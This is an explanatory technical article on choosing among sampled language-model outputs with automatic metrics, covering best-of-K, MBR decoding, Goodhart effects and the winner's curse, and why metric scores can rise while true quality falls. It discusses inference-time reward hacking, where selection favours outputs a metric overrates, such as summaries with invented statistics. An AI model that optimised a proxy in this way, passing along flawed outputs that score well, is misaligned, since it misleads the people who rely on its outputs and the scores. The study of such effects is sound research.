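# Choosing among sampled outputs with an automatic metric: when re-ranking improves them and when it only games the metric

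## How choosing among sampled candidates works

Generative language models, such as those behind chat assistants and translation services, produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling can give a different output on each run, so a single input can yield many candidates, such as ten summaries of one article or a hundred translations of one sentence. Re-ranking means scoring these candidates with an automatic metric and keeping the one with the highest score.

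Nearly all the top systems in recent translation contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used re-ranking to choose their outputs or prepare training data, as Chen, Lyu and colleagues note in *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026). Re-ranking doesn't require retraining the model, and it avoids relying on the model's probabilities, which are a poor guide to quality. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues cite earlier findings that translations get worse when the search for the most probable output becomes very wide, and that the most probable translation is often an empty string.

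### One selection, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model to summarise a news article, and the model samples K = 4 candidate summaries. The metric uses the article to score each summary separately. The program returns the summary with the highest score and discards the rest. A person then reads and judges that summary but has no part in choosing it. The metric is a proxy, a measure that the system optimises in place of the quality people care about.

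Write $x$ for the input, $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for the candidates and $m(x, y)$ for the metric's score. Best-of-K re-ranking returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; m(x, y_i),$$

that is, the candidate whose score is largest. It costs K generations and K scores. Most papers write N instead of K and call the method best-of-N.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect selection returns the 0.90 candidate. If the metric gives all four the same score, the program has to choose at random, and the expected quality is their average, about 0.74. A single sample with no metric would have the same expected quality.

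With the same four candidates, a metric that ties the two best for first place yields 0.80 on average, a little over a third of the possible gain over random choice. A metric that reliably ranks the 0.70 candidate first does worse than random choice, even though that candidate is the second-best. Only the order of the scores within the set affects what the user gets, not their size. Ties also occur in practice. The language model that Landesberg used as a metric could give any score from 0 to 100 but produced only about 20 distinct values, and about two-thirds of the pairs of comparable answers to the same prompt tied.

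### Choosing without a reference

Many metrics compare an output with a reference, a version written by a person. When a system is in use, there is no reference. Translation researchers have two main ways around this.

A quality estimation (QE) metric predicts a translation's quality from only the source text and the candidate. Selection has the same form as before, with $\mathrm{QE}(x, y_i)$ in place of $m(x, y_i)$. The metric scores each candidate independently, so K candidates need K scores.

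Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding lets the other candidates stand in for the missing reference. A similarity metric $u$ compares every candidate with every other, and the program returns the one with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} u(y_i, y_j).$$

The name "minimum Bayes risk" comes from statistics, where risk means expected loss. *Later-stage Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the older formulation, in which the loss between two translations is 1 minus their word-overlap score. A candidate similar to the others therefore has low risk.

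A model might produce three candidate translations: "the meeting is on Tuesday", "the meeting takes place on Tuesday" and "the meeting is on Thursday". If similarity is the number of words two sentences share, the first shares four words with each of the others, while the second and third share only three with each other, so MBR returns the first. That is sensible if Tuesday is right, but if most of the samples had mistranslated the day, MBR would have returned the wrong day. The method therefore depends on the model being, as Fernandes and colleagues put it, good in expectation.

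MBR needs about K² comparisons for K candidates, so 100 candidates require about 10,000 comparisons, while QE re-ranking requires 100 scores. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) treats this computation as negligible for word-overlap formulas but heavy for neural metrics, which run a large network for each comparison. Fernandes and colleagues reduced the computation by first using QE metrics to narrow the pool to a shortlist, then using MBR to pick from it. With 200 candidates and a shortlist of 50, MBR makes 2,500 comparisons instead of 40,000.

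Today, generating the candidates may take longer than scoring them. Chen and colleagues timed MBR with 512 candidates per segment of text, using three recent translation models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Generating the candidates took 53.52 seconds per segment on average, and scoring them took 1.40 seconds. In their setting, a higher K adds time mainly because more samples have to be generated, though a smaller translation model or a larger metric would shift that balance.

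### Families of metric

Word-overlap metrics are the oldest family still in wide use. BLEU, for translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference. ROUGE is a similar metric for summaries, and chrF compares characters instead of words. These metrics take little compute, but they give correct paraphrases lower scores and don't use the source text. In the example above, counting shared words gives the sentence with the wrong day and the harmless rewording the same similarity to "the meeting is on Tuesday".

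Trained translation metrics are neural networks that learn from human assessments of translations. COMET and BLEURT compare an output with a reference. COMET-QE, CometKiwi and MetricX-QE need no reference, so a program can use them directly for QE re-ranking. It can also combine several QE metrics in a weighted sum, with weights tuned on a separate set of translations. Fernandes and colleagues call this tuned re-ranking, as opposed to fixed re-ranking with a single metric.

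Reward models do the corresponding job for chat answers and summaries. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and for a given prompt a higher number should mean a better response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained one on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. For each pair, training minimises

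$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards mean a predicted 50% chance that a person prefers the first summary, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter the formula, and the zero point is arbitrary (the team set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero). Some reward models predict whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct, rather than whether people will like it.

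Language-model judges need no special training. A developer prompts a general-purpose language model to grade a response, for instance from 0 to 100, or to pick the better of two. GEMBA, a translation metric, prompts a language model to look for errors as a human annotator would.

### How people judge the result

The simplest human judgement is a pairwise preference, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Researchers then report how often judges preferred a system's output to a fixed comparison, such as a human-written summary. A rate of 50% means judges preferred the two equally often.

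In a rating task, the judge grades each output. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Fernandes and colleagues used a scale from 1 (no overlap in meaning with the source) to 5 (a perfect translation).

Error marking is slower and more detailed. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark every error in a translation and label its type and severity, and the penalties for the errors are added up. Fernandes and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error gets a total of 7. A lower total is better, though some papers, theirs included, convert it into a score where higher is better. ESA (Error Span Annotation) takes less work. Annotators mark the faulty passages and their severity, then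 score the whole translation from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

None of these is a perfect measure of quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, but the labellers still agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. One judgment of one output is therefore weak evidence, so studies of re-ranking average many judgments.

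### Three curves as K grows

Raising K changes three quantities, and they need not move together.

The metric's score of the chosen output goes up, or at least never goes down. Best-of-K takes the maximum of a set, and adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum. (MBR is an exception in the details, since each new candidate also changes the scores of the old ones.)

The quality of the best candidate also cannot fall as more samples are drawn, for the same reason. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formula for the case where answers are either right or wrong. If each sample is correct with probability $q$, the chance that K independent samples include a correct one is $1 - (1 - q)^K$. For $q$ = 0.01, the chance is about 10% with ten samples and 63% with a hundred. If $q$ is zero, the chance stays at zero however many samples are drawn.

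The remaining curve, human judgement of the chosen output, is the only one without such a guarantee, so it may rise, level off or fall.

When quality levels off as more candidates are sampled, the extra samples waste computation but do not harm the output. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from a small Llama 3 model on a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The share answered correctly after a reward model or majority vote chose the answer rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%, a gain of less than one percentage point for a hundred times the computation. Solutions were checked against known answers rather than rated by human judges, but the results show how large the gap can become between the best candidate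 available and the one chosen.

The number of candidates at which improvement levels off also differs between inputs. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, sampled 1,024 translations per sentence and measured how many candidates each sentence needed to reach 95% of its total improvement. For one translation model, about 60% of sentences reached that level within 128 candidates, while the others were still improving. The study measured improvement with COMET rather than human ratings, so the results reflect human judgement only as far as COMET tracks it.

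Sampling more candidates can also make the returned output worse. Suppose the metric ranks the four earlier candidates correctly and gives the best one, whose true quality is 0.90, a score of 0.80. The model then samples a fifth with a true quality of 0.60, which the metric wrongly scores 0.85. The program returns the fifth, so the reader gets an output of quality 0.60 even though the 0.90 candidate is still in the set. More samples mean more chances of drawing such a candidate, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises for any flawed reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with reward models, performance commonly rose with K and then fell. Whether performance falls, and how early, depends on how the metric's errors are distributed among the candidates.

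Choosing among sampled outputs with an automatic metric is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score rises whether the chosen outputs are better, no better, or worse, so someone who watches only the metric cannot tell which has happened.

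## Why the score keeps rising when quality does not

The gap between score and quality depends on the errors the metric makes. In the simplest statistical model, those errors are ordinary random noise, and quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality falls only when the metric makes a different kind of error, one that gives high scores to poor outputs.

### A baseline with normal errors

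Suppose a model samples many candidate summaries of one article. Let $S$ be the metric's score for a candidate and $Q$ its quality, meaning the average rating that a large panel of people would give it. We measure both in standard deviations from the candidates' average, so a candidate with $S = 0$ has an average score and one with $S = 2$ scores higher than about 98% of the others.

Assume that $S$ and $Q$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average quality of the candidates with a given score lies on a straight line:

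$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \rho s.$$

When the correlation between score and quality is $\rho$ = 0.5, candidates that score two standard deviations above the mean are, on average, one standard deviation above the mean in quality, though individual candidates vary widely around that average.

Best-of-K selects on score alone, so the winner's expected quality is the height of the line at the winning score. Averaged over many sets of K candidates, this gives

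$$E[S_{\text{chosen}}] = e_K, \qquad E[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \, e_K,$$

where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is zero for K = 1 and rises to about 1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16, 2.34 for K = 64 and 3.25 for K = 1,024. With $\rho$ = 0.5, the quality gains are half of these: 0.51, 0.88, 1.17 and 1.62. If people's ratings of the candidates had a standard deviation of 0.8 on a seven-point scale, choosing from 16 candidates would gain about 0.7 of a point.

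Both curves flatten as the number of candidates grows. Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.37 to quality, while going from 64 to 1,024 adds only 0.45 and takes 960 more samples. This happens because each further step above the mean of a bell curve is much rarer than the last. Thomas and Kwa (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that of the cases at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five.

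In this model, expected quality can't fall as long as $\rho$ is positive, because an extra candidate never lowers the winning score and a higher score means higher expected quality. If $\rho$ is zero, expected quality stays flat, and if $\rho$ is negative, it falls with each extra candidate. The score rises along the same curve in all three cases.

### The winner's curse

Even when selection improves quality, the winning score overstates the gain. We can calculate by how much if we model the raw score as quality plus error, $Q + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $Q$ and averages zero. The metric is then right on average. If quality has variance 1 and the error has variance $v$, the correlation between score and quality is $1/\sqrt{1+v}$, so a correlation of 0.5 means $v = 3$.

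The raw score has a standard deviation of 2, so the winner of 16 candidates scores on average 2 × 1.77, or about 3.53, above the mean. A quarter of that, 0.88, is quality, and the other 2.65 is error. The error averages zero across all candidates, but selection favours those that the metric happened to overrate.

This is the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it, and that bidder overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the idea to best-of-K re-ranking, with candidates in place of bidders. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. In the example, the error in the winning score averages 1.54 at K = 4 and 4.87 at K = 1,024.

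In the normal model, the top-scoring candidate still has the highest expected quality in its set, despite the curse. Anyone who knew the variances could correct its score by dividing the excess by four, which would leave the ranking unchanged. But the curse does inflate the estimated gain. A developer who took the raw score at face value would report an improvement of 3.53 when readers got 0.88. Quality itself falls only if higher scores go with lower quality somewhere in the range.

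### Only the top scores matter when K is large

The position of that range matters as much as its size. Replace each score with its percentile $u$ among all the candidates the model might produce for the input, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let $g(u)$ be the average quality of candidates at that percentile. The chance that all K candidates fall below $u$ is $u^K$, so the winner's percentile has density $K u^{K-1}$, and

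$$E[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = \int_0^1 g(u) \, K u^{K-1} \, du.$$

The highest-scoring of K candidates has an average percentile of K/(K + 1), which is 80% for K = 4, 94% for K = 16 and 99.9% for K = 1,024. As K rises, the chosen output therefore tends to come from a smaller fraction at the top of the score distribution. With a thousand candidates, how well the metric ranks the lower 95% hardly matters, provided its highest scores go to good outputs. A metric that is reliable except in the top 1% works well for K = 4 but badly for K = 1,024.

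The same fraction, K/(K + 1), limits how often the chosen output can beat a fresh sample on the metric. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound. Human preference for the chosen output rises less with K. In the normal model with $\rho$ = 0.5, the metric would prefer the chosen output to a fresh sample 80% of the time for K = 4 and 94% for K = 16, while people would prefer it about 65% and 74% of the time.

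### Errors with heavy tails

The normal model assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Thomas and Kwa dropped that assumption but still treated the score as quality plus an independent error. They modelled selection as accepting only outputs that score above a threshold, then raised the threshold without limit. Best-of-K is close to this because the winner usually comes from roughly the top 1/K of scores.

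Whether quality rises with the score depends on the tail of the metric's error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks as $x$ grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{ax} P(X > x)$ goes to infinity for every positive $a$, where $X$ is the error. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

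Suppose a candidate scores 6, and the score is the sum of its quality and an error. It might have 3 of each, or 6 of one and none of the other. If quality and error independently follow the standard normal distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$, the even split has a joint density proportional to $e^{-9}$ and the uneven split has one proportional to $e^{-18}$. The even split is about 8,000 times as likely, so a very high score is good evidence of at least some quality.

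Thomas and Kwa compare this with a heavy-tailed density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$. The lopsided split is now nearly three times as likely as the even one ($e^{-2.45}$ against $e^{-3.46}$), and for a total of 100 it is about 60 times as likely. A very high score then almost always has a single cause, either exceptional quality or an exceptional error, and it is nearly always the error if the error has the heavier tail.

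Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the metric's error is independent of quality, the effect of raising the acceptance threshold depends on the error's tail. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed) and the tail of quality is lighter by more than a linear factor, the expected quality of the accepted outputs returns to the average of an unselected output as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also model the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy. They find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normal and a strong one when its tail is heavy.

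When the metric's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, average quality can rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger, but not below where it started. Such errors have the same distribution for good and bad outputs, so better outputs still clear any threshold at least as often as worse ones. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that returning to the starting point is not catastrophic. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant the word as in "catastrophic forgetting", where a neural network trained on a new task loses its skill at an old one. They added that quality could fall below its starting point only if error and quality were dependent.

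Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the evidence for heavy tails was ambiguous for Starling, while a smaller reward model again gave roughly normal scores. They also searched for token strings with extreme rewards but found no rewards large enough to matter.

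This evidence comes from two small reward models and describes their scores, not their errors, which Kwa and colleagues could not observe directly. They consider it possible but unlikely that light-tailed scores hide heavy-tailed errors. The evidence is still useful for re-ranking. Sampling reveals little about one-in-a-billion outputs, but a program that picks from a thousand candidates will rarely have one among them, and 16,000 responses are more than enough to cover the part of the distribution that matters for it.

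If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, quality would never fall. But it did fall in earlier experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on quality, but they don't rule out that stronger searches would find heavy-tailed errors, or that the reward models in those experiments had them.

### Errors that go with bad quality

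Thomas and Kwa listed independence among their two strongest assumptions and expected it to fail in practice. The other, that optimisation works like accepting outputs above a threshold, is a fair description of re-ranking. A reviewer of their post called independence implausible because a proxy that tracks the goal in familiar cases may be unrelated to it, or even opposed to it, elsewhere. The reviewer's example was smiling faces, which usually indicate happy people but would not in a world full of lifeless copies of faces. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, 2024) drops the assumption for training a model against a reward, but the results that guarantee good outcomes for light-tailed errors still depend on it.

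The problem remains even when the metric is right on average. Kwa and colleagues describe a metric whose error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality in their example follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exactly right for the best and worst candidates, those with quality above 1 or below −1. For the rest, the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

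About one in 740 samples scores above 3 because the candidate really is that good, while about one in 20 does so because a middling candidate had a lucky error. Average quality is about 0.57 among candidates scoring above 2 and drops to about 0.34 among those scoring above 3. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average for very high thresholds as zero, but it is 1, because the middling candidates that clear a very high threshold are mostly near the upper edge of their band and need slightly less luck. Their conclusion still holds. Expected quality would rise without limit if the errors had the same spread at every level of quality, but making the metric more accurate on excellent candidates puts a ceiling on it.

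Quality falls further when the metric rewards a defect. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 has a defect that always puts it first in the metric's ranking, and people rate these candidates at −3, three standard deviations below average. For example, a summary might contain a confident invented statistic that the metric scores as useful detail. The other candidates follow the normal model with $\rho$ = 0.5.

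The chance that none of K candidates has the fault is $0.99^K$. In that case the expected quality is $0.5\,e_K$, as before. Otherwise the program returns a faulty candidate, with quality −3. Together,

$$E[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = 0.99^K \times 0.5\, e_K \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.99^K).$$

For K = 4, the chance of no fault is 0.961, and the result is 0.961 × 0.515 − 3 × 0.039 = 0.38. For K = 8, it is 0.923 × 0.712 − 3 × 0.077 = 0.43. For K = 16, it is 0.851 × 0.883 − 3 × 0.149 = 0.31, and for K = 64 it is 0.526 × 1.172 − 3 × 0.474 = −0.81. The table also includes the normal model with no faults and a version in which the 1% of candidates that the metric overrates are of average quality instead of bad. For the score column, the overrated candidates get a fixed score of 6, far above an ordinary candidate's score.

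| K | Chance of an overrated candidate in the set | Expected score of the chosen output | Quality: no overrated candidates | Quality: overrated ones are average (0) | Quality: overrated ones are bad (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.39 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 47% | 4.08 | 1.17 | 0.62 | −0.81 |
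| 1,024 | almost 100% | 6.00 | 1.62 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

When the overrated candidates are average, quality rises and then drifts back to zero, much as it does with independent heavy-tailed errors, but when they are bad, it falls far below the starting point. The score column is the same in both cases and rises throughout.

Expected quality peaks when the expected loss from adding another candidate begins to exceed the expected gain. If none of the first six candidates is faulty, an ordinary seventh raises expected quality by about 0.043. The seventh also has a 1% chance of being faulty, which would replace an output of quality about 0.68 with one of −3. That is an expected loss of 0.037, so the seventh candidate is still worth adding. The eighth adds only 0.036 and again risks about 0.037, so quality peaks at K = 7, just above its value at K = 8. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is faulty, the same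 calculation puts the peak near K = 50.

Ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault. Across all candidates, score and quality still correlate positively, at about 0.26. Someone who read 100 randomly sampled candidates would have a 37% chance of seeing no faulty ones. But re-ranking with K = 64 would show a faulty output to almost half of readers.

### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by KL divergence instead of K, so that they can compare re-ranking with methods that retrain the model. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the model's original distribution. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

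The percentile formula gives the divergence for best-of-K in two steps. The original percentiles are uniform, with density 1, so the ratio of new to old is $K u^{K-1}$ and its logarithm is $\log K + (K-1)\log u$. For the winner of K candidates, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/K$. The result is

$$D_K = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

This formula is exact when every possible output has a vanishingly small probability and no two outputs share a score. Many earlier papers treated it as exact in general, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the metric prefers. For any K, selection can at most return the preferred output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at K = 64 and keeps growing with K.

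The formula overstates the divergence when the same output appears more than once among the candidates. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the overstatement is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$, which is less than 0.01 nats when $\delta$ is one in a million and K = 64. Long summaries will usually meet this condition, but a short sentence with one obvious translation may not, because a large share of the samples can be identical. Ties in the metric's scores also reduce the true divergence, because choosing at random among tied candidates changes the distribution less.

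In the normal model, the quality gain grows roughly as the square root of this divergence, $D_K$. For large $K$, the expected maximum $e_K$ is close to $\sqrt{2 \log K}$ and $D_K$ is close to $\log K - 1$, so $e_K$ is roughly $\sqrt{2 D_K}$ and the quality gain is roughly $\rho \sqrt{2 D_K}$.

| K | $D_K$ (nats) | $\sqrt{2 D_K}$ | Actual score gain $e_K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
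| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.44 | 3.25 |

The square root also limits other ways of choosing outputs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a short proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* for normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. By a standard inequality from information theory, a method with divergence $D$ can raise average quality by at most $D/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive number $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, which gives a maximum gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. In the table, best-of-K comes within 10% of this maximum, so with a perfect metric it would gain nearly as much quality as its divergence allows. The same proof with the sign of quality reversed shows that a bad metric can't lower average quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$.

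Aouad and colleagues derive another ceiling from the data used to train the metric. People who compare M pairs of responses see at most 2M different responses, and in the paper's model their comparisons give no information about any others. The gain in quality is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond that point, more divergence cannot improve quality. The ceiling rises very slowly with M, and doubling it requires raising M to roughly the fourth power. The paper's model is simplified, since a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones, and $p$ captures this only crudely.

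Quality can stop rising below either ceiling. In the rare-fault example, it peaks at K = 7, where the divergence is only 1.09 nats. Experiments with stand-in judges have also found that quality rises roughly with the square root of the divergence and then declines.

A small divergence also gives little protection when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. For example, if one output in a million scores 1,000, raising the frequency of such outputs to 1 in 100 adds about 10 to the average score. The divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. If quality is light-tailed, its average barely moves, because 99% of outputs are unchanged.

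Best-of-K selection multiplies the probability of any output by at most K, because the density of the selected output's score quantile u is $K u^{K-1}$, which never exceeds K. With K = 64, an output that has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled has at most a 64-in-a-million chance of being selected. Faults therefore do little harm when K is well below 1 divided by their frequency, unless they are extremely bad.

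### Whether quality can have more than one peak

In the rare-fault example, quality rises to a single peak and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem meant to show that this pattern is general. The theorem applies to a family of selection methods controlled by one setting, such as K, if the family meets two conditions. First, raising the setting must shift probability steadily from lower to higher scores, meaning that for any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's increases with the score. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting must also increase with the score. Best-of-K meets both conditions, because the ratio of the densities for two values of K is proportional to a positive power of $u$, and the rate of change is $1/K + \log u$.

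By the theorem, the expected value of any bounded, non-negative true reward then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The four possible shapes are steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward hacking", and a fall followed by a rise, which they call "reward grokking".

The claim is too broad as stated. Suppose quality is 1 for candidates between the 37th and 90th percentiles of the score and between the 95th and 99.99th percentiles, and 0 everywhere else. That is bounded and non-negative. The expected quality of the winner is

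$$0.9^K - 0.37^K + 0.9999^K - 0.95^K,$$

which is 0.82 at K = 4, 0.74 at K = 14, 0.98 at K = 100 and 0.37 at K = 10,000. Quality has two peaks, with a dip between them. The proof goes wrong where it relies on a mathematical result about how often a weighted average can change sign. That result applies to the average of a fixed function, while the function in the proof itself changes with K.

The theorem does hold under the stricter condition that average quality $g(u)$ rises and then falls only once as the score percentile increases. For best-of-K, the curve of expected quality against K can't cross any level more often than $g(u)$ does, which is at most twice under this condition. A curve with two peaks would cross some level at least three times, so the best-of-K curve can't have two peaks. The rare-fault example meets the condition because quality rises with the score up to the 99th percentile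 and then drops to −3.

Whether a real metric meets this condition has to be tested. A metric with several weaknesses, each at a different score level, might not meet it. An average over many prompts might not either. Even if quality peaks only once on each prompt, the metric may break down at the 90th percentile on some prompts and at the 99.9th on others, and the average curve can then fall and rise again. Someone who sets K by looking for the peak may therefore not have reached the best K when quality first declines.

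## What makes a metric good or bad at picking the best candidate

Researchers usually validate a metric by correlating its scores with quality ratings of many outputs. Over a whole dataset, that correlation mostly compares outputs for different inputs. Best-of-K re-ranking only compares outputs for the same input, and a metric can be good at one kind of comparison and poor at the other.

### Prompt averages and deviations

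Some prompts are so easy that almost any answer is good, while others defeat the model nearly every time. To separate this from differences between candidates, write $S_{x,i}$ for the score of candidate $i$ for prompt $x$ and $Q_{x,i}$ for its quality. Each is the sum of the prompt's average and the candidate's deviation from it:

$$S_{x,i} = \bar S_x + s_{x,i}, \qquad Q_{x,i} = \bar Q_x + q_{x,i}.$$

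All candidates for a prompt share its average, so the average can't affect which of them scores highest. Only the deviations matter for selection.

Suppose an easy question has two answers of quality 91 and 89, which the metric scores 89 and 91, and a hard question has two answers of quality 41 and 39, which it scores 39 and 41. Across the four answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.997 because the metric scores the easy question's answers much higher than the hard question's. But it picks the worse answer to each question, and the within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between the deviations $s$ and $q$, is −1.

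The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

$$r_{\text{overall}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{(1-w_S)(1-w_Q)} \;+\; r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{w_S\,w_Q}.$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and their average quality, and $w_S$ and $w_Q$ are the shares of the variance in score and in quality that lie within prompts. If most of the variance lies between prompts, the within-prompt correlation has little effect on the overall correlation.

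A metric can agree better with human grades across a dataset without changing which candidates it picks. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rank the documents found for each search query. They then used five yes/no questions about each document to put the scores for all queries on one scale. This raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, but the order of documents within every query stayed the same. If the documents had been candidate answers, re-ranking would have returned the same ones.

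### Overall agreement and recovery in a large test

Recovery measures how useful a metric is for selection. It is the share of the gain from perfect selection that the metric achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the metric's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best candidates} - \text{quality of random picks}}.$$

In the normal model of the previous section, selecting by the metric gains $\rho\,e_K$ and perfect selection gains $e_K$, so recovery equals the within-prompt correlation $\rho$ for any K.

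Landesberg measured both on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 graded each answer, and a reference label between 0 and 1 served as the measure of its true quality.

The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. GPT-5's scores put the best answer first 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

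Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so by the formula above, agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47 overall correlation. A judge with the same prompt averages that could not tell candidates apart would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only about 0.63.

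The labels are scores released with the answers, not fresh human votes, and Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality. They probably come from Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and a similar set of Llama systems. GPT-5 produced the labels in that paper, and the same version later served as Landesberg's judge. If these are the same labels, the 21.0% measures how well one set of automatic scores reproduces another. The split into averages and deviations holds for any labels, but the size of the gap could differ with human ratings.

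Landesberg also compared five language models as judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

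For all five, recovery is within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, roughly as the normal model predicts. GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it is related to GPT-5, if GPT-5 did supply the labels.

Recalibration, which converts raw scores into estimates of the labels, did not improve selection. Conversions that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

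Within-prompt figures also depend on how different the candidates are. Each prompt in Landesberg's data had a fifth, deliberately bad answer. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart. A test that includes obviously bad candidates therefore overstates how well the metric will work for choosing among similar ones.

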